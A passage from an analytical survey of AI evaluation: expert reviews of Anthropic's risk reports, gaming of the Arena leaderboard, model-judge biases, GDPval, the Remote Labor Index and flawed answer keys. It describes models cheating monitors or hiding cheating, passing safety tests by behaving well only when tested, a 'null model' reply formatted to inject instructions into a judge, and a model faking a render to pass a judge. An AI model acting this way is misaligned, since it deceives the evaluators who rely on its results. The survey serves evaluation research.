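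METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. METR prefers fixing the scorer, which removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding concealment.

### Reviewing a claim about safety

Developers also use test results to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which it defines as models pursuing aims nobody intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Cheating is a particular problem for safety claims, because a model could pass a safety test by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models have hidden abilities.

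In October, three METR researchers published an expert review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

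They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version still changed their assessment, because they suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. For a review of an earlier risk report in March, METR (2026) could also use its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

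METR had much more access for an assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

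## Chat: public votes and model judges

AI companies have gamed the best-known public voting site for chatbots, even though people grade the answers and there is no scoring program for a model to tamper with. Public votes, unlike expert reviews, cost the companies almost nothing, so they could test many versions of a model and keep the one that voters liked best.

### Two answers and a vote

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, calls it a tie, or says both are bad, and only then sees the models' names.

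Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one rubric consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on about 50 models. They received no payment but could use the models for free.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that had met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every contestant a rating and picks the ratings that best fit all the results. On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

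P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. In early September 2026, according to a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points and GLM-5.3 was twentieth with 1482. The difference is 25 points, and 25/400 is 0.0625. Since 10^(−0.0625) is about 0.866, P is 1/1.866, or 53.6%. The table applies the same formula to other opponents of Claude Fable 5:

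| Opponent | Rank | Rating | Chance that a voter prefers Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1505 | 50.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 1489 | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 1482 | 53.6% |

A lead of 100 points would mean an expected win rate of 64%. Someone choosing between the first and the twentieth model would therefore do better to compare their prices or try both. Claude Fable 5's rating had a margin of error of 5 points, so the model was effectively tied with the next two.

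The questions visitors ask on Arena are not representative of the work people do with AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time, the site rejected requests longer than 12,000 characters, so a thirty-page lease would have been several times too long. In March 2026, Arena added a separate leaderboard for questions about uploaded PDF files.

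### Private tests on a public site

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers were testing anonymous variants of their models on the site and publishing only the score they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

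Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to show how luck raises the best score among several variants. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its better score benefits from that noise.

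LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. A gain of 11 points would change only about 2 votes in 100, but in September 2026 it would have raised the eighth-ranked model's score to that of the second.

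LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should. This defence is reasonable as long as the version visitors like best is also the most useful.

### Who gets the questions

Each time developers test a model on Arena, they also see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this gap arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

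These data are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests in one sample from December 2024, 7.3% turned up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran the multiple-choice test MMLU to see whether any improvement carried over:

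| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's advertised "112%" gain. LMArena objected that GPT-4o, not human voters, had judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on Arena itself. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the gain was narrow, but only weakly, because a multiple-choice test of knowledge is unlikely to show whether a model has become better at conversation.

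*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, with no announcement. This can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. In a simulation with four models where the mix of questions changed halfway through, retiring one model at that point produced a different ranking of the four than keeping them all.

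Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and they began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing their own model less often than its rivals.

### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it heavily promoted Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Arena. The model on Arena was an "experimental chat version", not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests, but struggle with* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the standard version, which came 32nd.

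LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems with the software that ran the models. But Meta could do well on Arena without any test answers, as long as it knew what visitors liked.

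The fall of 30 places overstates the difference, because the gaps between ratings were often tiny. The Decoder also notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list, so a high rank was doubtful evidence of quality for other companies' models too.

### The new rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, perhaps three. Arena did neither. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, and Arena still gives them the conversations.

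Arena did tighten other rules. It lists only models that the public can use, which would exclude a special version like Meta's unless the company released it. If a developer offers a model on Arena shortly before launch and then releases a different one, Arena takes the score down until it can test the released model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. In the same week, Arena began discarding votes from users whose choices looked arbitrary.

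Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a model that ranked high by chance will drop in the rankings. It doesn't help against a model tuned to please voters, since new voters will probably like the same long answers and emoticons as the earlier ones did.

### Correcting for style

Arena adjusts for this statistically. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimate the models' ratings together with how much an answer gains from its length, headings, bold text and lists, so the ratings reflect what is left after those effects are removed. They measure length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, so 520 words against 500 counts for little (20/1,020, or 0.02), while 40 words against 20 counts for a lot (20/60, or 0.33).

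The correction dropped GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had by far the largest effect of the features it corrected for. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emojis and emotional tone to those features.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell padding from useful detail. An answer that works through a calculation step by step is longer than a bare result and often better, so the correction may take away credit the model deserved. They propose experiments that vary length at random to settle this. The effects of style also depend on the task. Arena found different effects for web search, and in August 2025 it left the correction off by default on that leaderboard.

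A style correction can remove only the features somebody thought to measure. With the original version of the correction switched on, Meta's experimental model fell from second place to fifth, still far above the standard model's 32nd. The two models may have differed in more than style, but a count of headings and bold words would also miss some aspects of style, such as a friendly manner.

### Arena's standing in 2026

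None of this hurt Arena's business much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The money comes from a service launched in September 2025, which sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason not to offend them. There is no evidence that this has changed the rankings. Outsiders can check them to some extent, because Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

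In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard based on the hardest 5.5% of requests, along with eight others for occupational fields such as law and medicine. People who ask difficult questions probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but they may still be unable to judge the answers. Since June 2026, Arena has also gone beyond votes with a leaderboard for agents that uses signs of satisfaction in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent has made or tell it to try again.

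### Model judges instead of voters

Public votes are slow to collect, even if they are free. Arena requires at least 1,000 before it publishes a rating, and a developer that changes its model every day can't wait that long. A model judge can compare hundreds of answers within minutes. In AlpacaEval, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, a judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed reference model. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

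As mentioned earlier, model judges are biased towards long answers, the answer they read first, and answers from their own family of models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length, similar to Arena's, that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge's bias towards length had been stronger than that of human voters.

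Position bias is easier to correct. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model whose answers always came first would score 60% against an equally good model. Showing the judge every pair in both orders cancels out this advantage, but the evaluator has to pay for twice as many judgements.

Changing the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward models from its own family. If a judge made by one company scores models from that company and its rivals, an evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the company's models are better or just closer to the judge's own style. Using judges from several companies helps, although they may share other biases.

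People have similar weaknesses. Arena sometimes turns an ordinary chat into a comparison between two models, and in May 2026 it reported two biases in the votes from these comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, perhaps because their style fitted the conversation so far. Arena now corrects for both biases.

A more serious problem is that a judge may reward the wrong things. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) compared model judges' preferences with direct measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. The judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. Arena's voters also care a great deal about style, so a judge's agreement with Arena is only limited evidence that it rewards the right things.

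### An answer that ignored the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues demonstrated a model judge's weakness with a "null model", a program that gives the same uninformative reply to every request. The null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the correction for length.

The cheating reply was written to look like part of the judge's own instructions. The judge receives its instructions, the question and both answers as a single text, and a cleverly formatted answer can confuse it about where one part ends and the next begins. The cheat worked without access to the questions, so keeping them private would not have stopped it.

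AlpacaEval's close agreement with Arena did not protect it from the null model, which a human voter would have rejected immediately. Researchers had measured that agreement on ordinary models that were trying to answer, so it did not show how the judge would handle a reply designed to deceive it. The failure is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, with an adversary added.

The experiment's judge, a version of GPT-4, is long out of date, but the weakness remains. The 2026 Berkeley audit of agent benchmarks still listed judges that treat text in an answer as instructions among its eight classes of fault. Newer judges may well be harder to fool, but evaluators would be unwise to assume so without first attacking their own judge. It also takes little effort to submit the same answer to every question in a new benchmark and see what it scores.

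### What experts add

Ordinary voters and experts often agree. Chiang and colleagues found Arena's votes highly consistent with expert ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, however, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and model judges compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors earned better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Both results can be right, because a high agreement rate can hide failures on the answers that matter most. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs, one answer is visibly better, and voters agree with experts on 80% of these. In the other ten, the more fluent answer contains an error that only an expert would notice, like the wrong notice period in the lease summary, and voters agree with experts on just 20%. The overall agreement rate is 74%, but a developer that trained its model on those votes would still teach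 it to write fluent answers that contain such errors.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tried to solve the problem by asking graders to score different qualities separately, including accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. They found that this significantly improved the model judges' grading, especially on facts, but not the crowd workers'. One likely reason is that asking graders to check facts helps only if they know the facts or are willing to look them up.

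Expertise is harder to establish when there are no facts to check. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists in communication rated conversations in which one person tries to support another. Each specialist made 1,050 ratings, using the same questions that crowd workers had answered. Language models came close to the specialists' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowd workers. The specialists also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared outlook. They still disagreed at times, and the paper warns against treating their ratings as the correct answers.

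These results suggest that a good model judge can replace lay raters more easily than experts, and that experts' time is best spent checking the judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) took this approach to emotional support from chatbots. Model judges labelled a large collection of answers, and two people from a professional counselling programme independently labelled 60 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers included extra answers likely to contain one rare type of response, because a random sample of 60 might have had too few examples to show whether the judges could recognise it.

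At the earlier hypothetical price of $100 per answer, those 120 expert labels would cost $12,000. The evaluator can then use the judge on thousands of similar answers, but needs to check it again whenever it changes or developers start training their models to get high scores from it.

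## Office work: professionals compare the results

In OpenAI's GDPval, as in Arena, judges choose between two pieces of work, but GDPval's judges are professionals who compare documents from their own occupation. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a client would accept AI work on real freelance projects. In 2026, GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but evaluators judged its work acceptable on only 6.3% of the freelance projects.

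### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It selected those with the highest total wages among occupations that consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write the tasks, and reviewers checked each task five times on average.

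Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review published by Epoch AI, summarise some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment has to send a prospective client a quote. The test goes like this:

1. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and return the quote as an Excel file.
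2. Another professional in the same occupation receives the request, the spreadsheet and two unlabelled quotes, one from the model and one from a human professional.
3. The grader picks the better quote or calls a tie, and gives reasons.

A model's score is usually the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and used these for the expert grading.

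### The price of one result

OpenAI ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three professionals grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model requires about 2,000 expert hours, or a year of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is about $200,000. A developer testing a new version every week would spend more than $10 million a year.

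The true number of hours is probably higher. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task. At that speed, one model would need about 3,600 hours of grading, but graders presumably got faster once they knew a task. The wage could be lower than $100. Patwardhan and colleagues use median wages for each occupation to value a first review at $86. By that measure, the total would be about $170,000 even at the slower speed. They admit that people this experienced probably cost more than the median.

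Anyone who uses the AI's work has to pay for checking too. By the paper's figures, a professional's version of a task costs $361 on average, and GPT-5's costs about 76 cents, or 474 times less. But suppose a professional spends $86 reviewing GPT-5's version and then redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough, which is 61% of the time. The average cost is then

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

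a saving of only 15%. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same procedure costs about $400, more than not using AI at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a professional's own work also needs checking and the calculation leaves that out. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Is 66% close to 71%?

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate agreement by scoring a loss 0, a tie 0.5 and a win 1, then subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Both figures should be compared with 50%, the average agreement from choosing between win and loss by coin toss. The automated grader is 15.7 points above chance and an expert is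 20.8 points above, so the grader's margin over chance is about three-quarters of an expert's.

A simplified calculation gives the error rate for a single verdict. Suppose one of the two documents is always truly better, and experts make their mistakes independently. If each expert is right 82% of the time, two of them will agree about 71% of the time. A grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 74% of the time, so it is wrong in roughly one case out of four, compared with fewer than one in five for an expert.

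A single expert's verdict, like the automated grader's, is a weak signal, but OpenAI can strengthen it by paying for more experts. Taking the majority verdict of three raises accuracy to about 91%, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. Running the automated grader three times would probably help much less, since it is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Agreement rates also depend on the models tested. If a model loses 90% of its comparisons, a grader could agree with the experts 90% of the time by always choosing the professional's document. In OpenAI's data, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable when a model's work is about as good as a person's, which is also when buyers most need a reliable comparison.

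The automated grader had other weaknesses:

- OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures because the grader often couldn't mark them or was unlikely to do so reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech.
- Its agreement with experts was lower for OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the bias of model judges towards their own family.

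OpenAI made the grader public but still recommends expert comparison.

### Black squares and em dashes

Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on the appearance of its documents and slides. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right, but lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors.

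OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a prompt that applied to any office task. Its instructions included avoiding characters that often display badly, and converting every page to an image and inspecting it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points.

The professionals were right to mark down documents full of black squares, since a client would have complained too. But a buyer might take a five-point lead on GDPval as evidence of better analysis, when the lower-scoring model only needed to be told to look at its pages. A badly laid out slide is also much easier to notice than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

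The comparisons were not fully blind either. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the writing unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with strong views on one of these companies could have guessed whose work it was, although there is no evidence of how often that happened.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of the documents that lost for GPT-5. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged it bad or worse, including 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's version was better, which is further evidence of how much professionals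 disagree.

### How scores rose in 2026

By February 2026, the best GDPval score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI had not stated how many judges it used in evaluations after the original paper. This makes it hard to know whether OpenAI kept paying for thousands of hours of grading, or how large the newer scores' margin of error is.

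Some tasks have also become easier with time. More than half of the GDPval tasks involve research, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested in 2026 can look up what happened.

Brand and Burnham discuss GDPval-AA, an independent version of GDPval from the ranking company Artificial Analysis that replaces the experts with a model. It uses the 220 public tasks and originally had Gemini 3 Pro choose between two models' documents. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version uses a panel of model judges and gives each model being tested up to 250 turns to do the work.

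GDPval-AA turns these verdicts into ratings like Arena's. On a recent leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points. The comparisons don't include the professionals' documents, so a rating can't show whether any model's work is as good as a person's. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same.

Artificial Analysis has since developed its own office test, AA-Briefcase, one of nine tests in its current index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately from the quality of the analysis. It also has a pass-or-fail rubric for whether the model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. With separate scores, a reader can at least see whether a model is ahead because of its layout.

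OpenAI also seems to have moved on from GDPval. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, don't include GDPval. For professional work, they list some of OpenAI's internal tasks and other benchmarks, such as AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which leaves far more room for improvement than a score of 84.9%.

### Would a client accept the work?

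*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that people had already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to supply past projects. They paid an average of $41 for each project, including the client's brief, any input files and the finished work. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, whose original price averaged $633. Buying old work made the tasks cheap to build, much as SWE-bench saved money by using old bug fixes.

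The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, but a few very long projects raise that figure, and the median was 11.5 hours. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and anything that graders couldn't inspect in a web browser.

Three people grade each AI result, and the majority decides. The graders see the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work, and judge whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

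Manus, the best of the first six agents, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were obvious. One video was eight seconds long when the brief called for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one picture to the next. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some results had several faults.

Graders can spot such failures quickly, which makes grading cheap. The average verdict took 11.4 minutes, so having three graders judge each of 240 projects takes about 137 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $13,700 per model, about a fifteenth of the estimate for GDPval. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the online leaderboard, still describes manual grading as too slow and expensive for testing new agents often.

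The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The high figure therefore doesn't show that graders agree on which projects to accept. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time, both of which would make evaluation more expensive.

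### The rise to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 had 15 projects accepted (6.3%), Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 (8.3%) and Claude Fable 5 had 38 (15.8%). The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5's lead probably isn't.

Part of the increase may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the spending limit was reached. That limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose output costs more, and $50 for the others. Testing Fable 5 could therefore cost up to $36,000 before grading, more than twice the estimated cost of the grading itself.

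The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an agent that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software. The researchers adjusted this judge until its average acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
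| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it might be good enough for a developer who only wants to know which version is better. But its estimates of how much work the newer models could do were two to three times too high.

One reason is that the judge had trouble using the software the projects required. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture didn't match the model, but a judge that can't reliably use 3D software may look only at the picture.

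Even a fairly low error rate can greatly inflate a score when most of the work is bad. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so the judge accepted at least 28 projects that people rejected. That is about one in eight of the 225 projects people rejected, and it was enough to almost triple the score. If people had accepted 85% of the projects, wrongly accepting an eighth of the rest would have added only about two percentage points.

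### Why did the two tests disagree?

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a third test of professional work from the company Mercor:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main type of work | Research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Design, video and other multimedia |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
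| Source of the tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them to be hard for AI | Freelancers' past projects |
| Grader | Experts | A model with a rubric | People |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain the gap between 74% and 4% well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and a much lower top score than GDPval. Models did worse on longer tasks within GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

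The type of work probably matters most. GDPval mostly calls for text and Microsoft Office files, which language models handle well. Graders had to inspect the results of Remote Labor Index projects in a browser, so the projects lean towards images, video and 3D models, where agents are weaker. The few early successes included audio editing and logos, as well as report writing and interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

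Poor tools lowered the early scores. Programs such as Photoshop didn't run on the agents' computers, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. The researchers improved the tools and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%.

GDPval's graders received unlabelled documents, while those for the Remote Labor Index knew which version was the freelancer's and used it as the standard. Knowing this could have made them harsher towards the AI, but it can hardly explain corrupted files and eight-second videos. GDPval's graders also spent far longer on each comparison, so its higher scores are unlikely to have come from less careful checking.

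Both tests are easier than a real job in at least one way, because the model receives everything it needs at the start. When OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham expect that even if a model scored perfectly, people would delegate more tasks to AI but AI would not replace whole occupations.

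Nobody has yet applied one standard to both sets of tasks to separate the effect of the work from the effect of the grading. OpenAI asked about acceptability only for GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. Asking one expert per GDPval task whether a client would accept a new model's work would take roughly 220 hours and cost about $22,000 at the assumed wage.

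## Mathematics: final answers, marked proofs and machine-checked proofs

Cheap grading works better in mathematics than in any other field covered here. If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check it more reliably than most experts can. Most mathematics benchmarks use the much cruder method of comparing a final answer with a key, and they have many of the same faults as the software and office tests.

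### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in subjects from chemistry to classics. Each question is short-answer or multiple-choice, and a model judge checks the reply against the answer key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, got nearly 1,000 experts to write the questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. The prizes total $500,000, or $200 per public question. That is cheap for graduate-level work, mainly because most accepted questions won no money.

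A question went to reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms and expect the element to be a solid. The exam's reviewers didn't have to verify a question writer's reasoning in full if that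 would take more than five minutes. Scale AI later checked biology, chemistry and health questions itself and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

Accepting only questions that the models got wrong probably made this worse. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer to one of those doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

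Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, so a 29% error rate there would mean that about 5% of the whole exam has wrong answers. FutureHouse did not check the mathematics. A few wrong answer keys hardly mattered when GPT-4o scored 2.7%, or even when GPT-5 scored 25.3%. But the best score on the public leaderboard had reached about 38% by early 2026, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). As models improve, wrong answer keys will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

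For FrontierMath, Epoch AI hired a smaller, more carefully chosen group of mathematicians to write the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Most of the problems remain unpublished. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and promised only verbally not to train on it. That promise matters more because only final answers are marked, so a model that has memorised an answer gets full marks for the problem without doing any mathematics.

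Epoch AI has since added a second part, which *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes as a separate collection of unsolved research problems. Their answers cannot leak because nobody has solved them yet. OpenAI also tests unreleased models on open problems, and reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that one such test produced a disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. But open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to check the proof.

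### A right answer and half a proof

The fifth problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how much an answer key can miss. Contestants had to find every positive whole number *k* for which

(1/(*n* + 1)) × (the sum of the *k*-th powers of the numbers in row *n* of Pascal's triangle)

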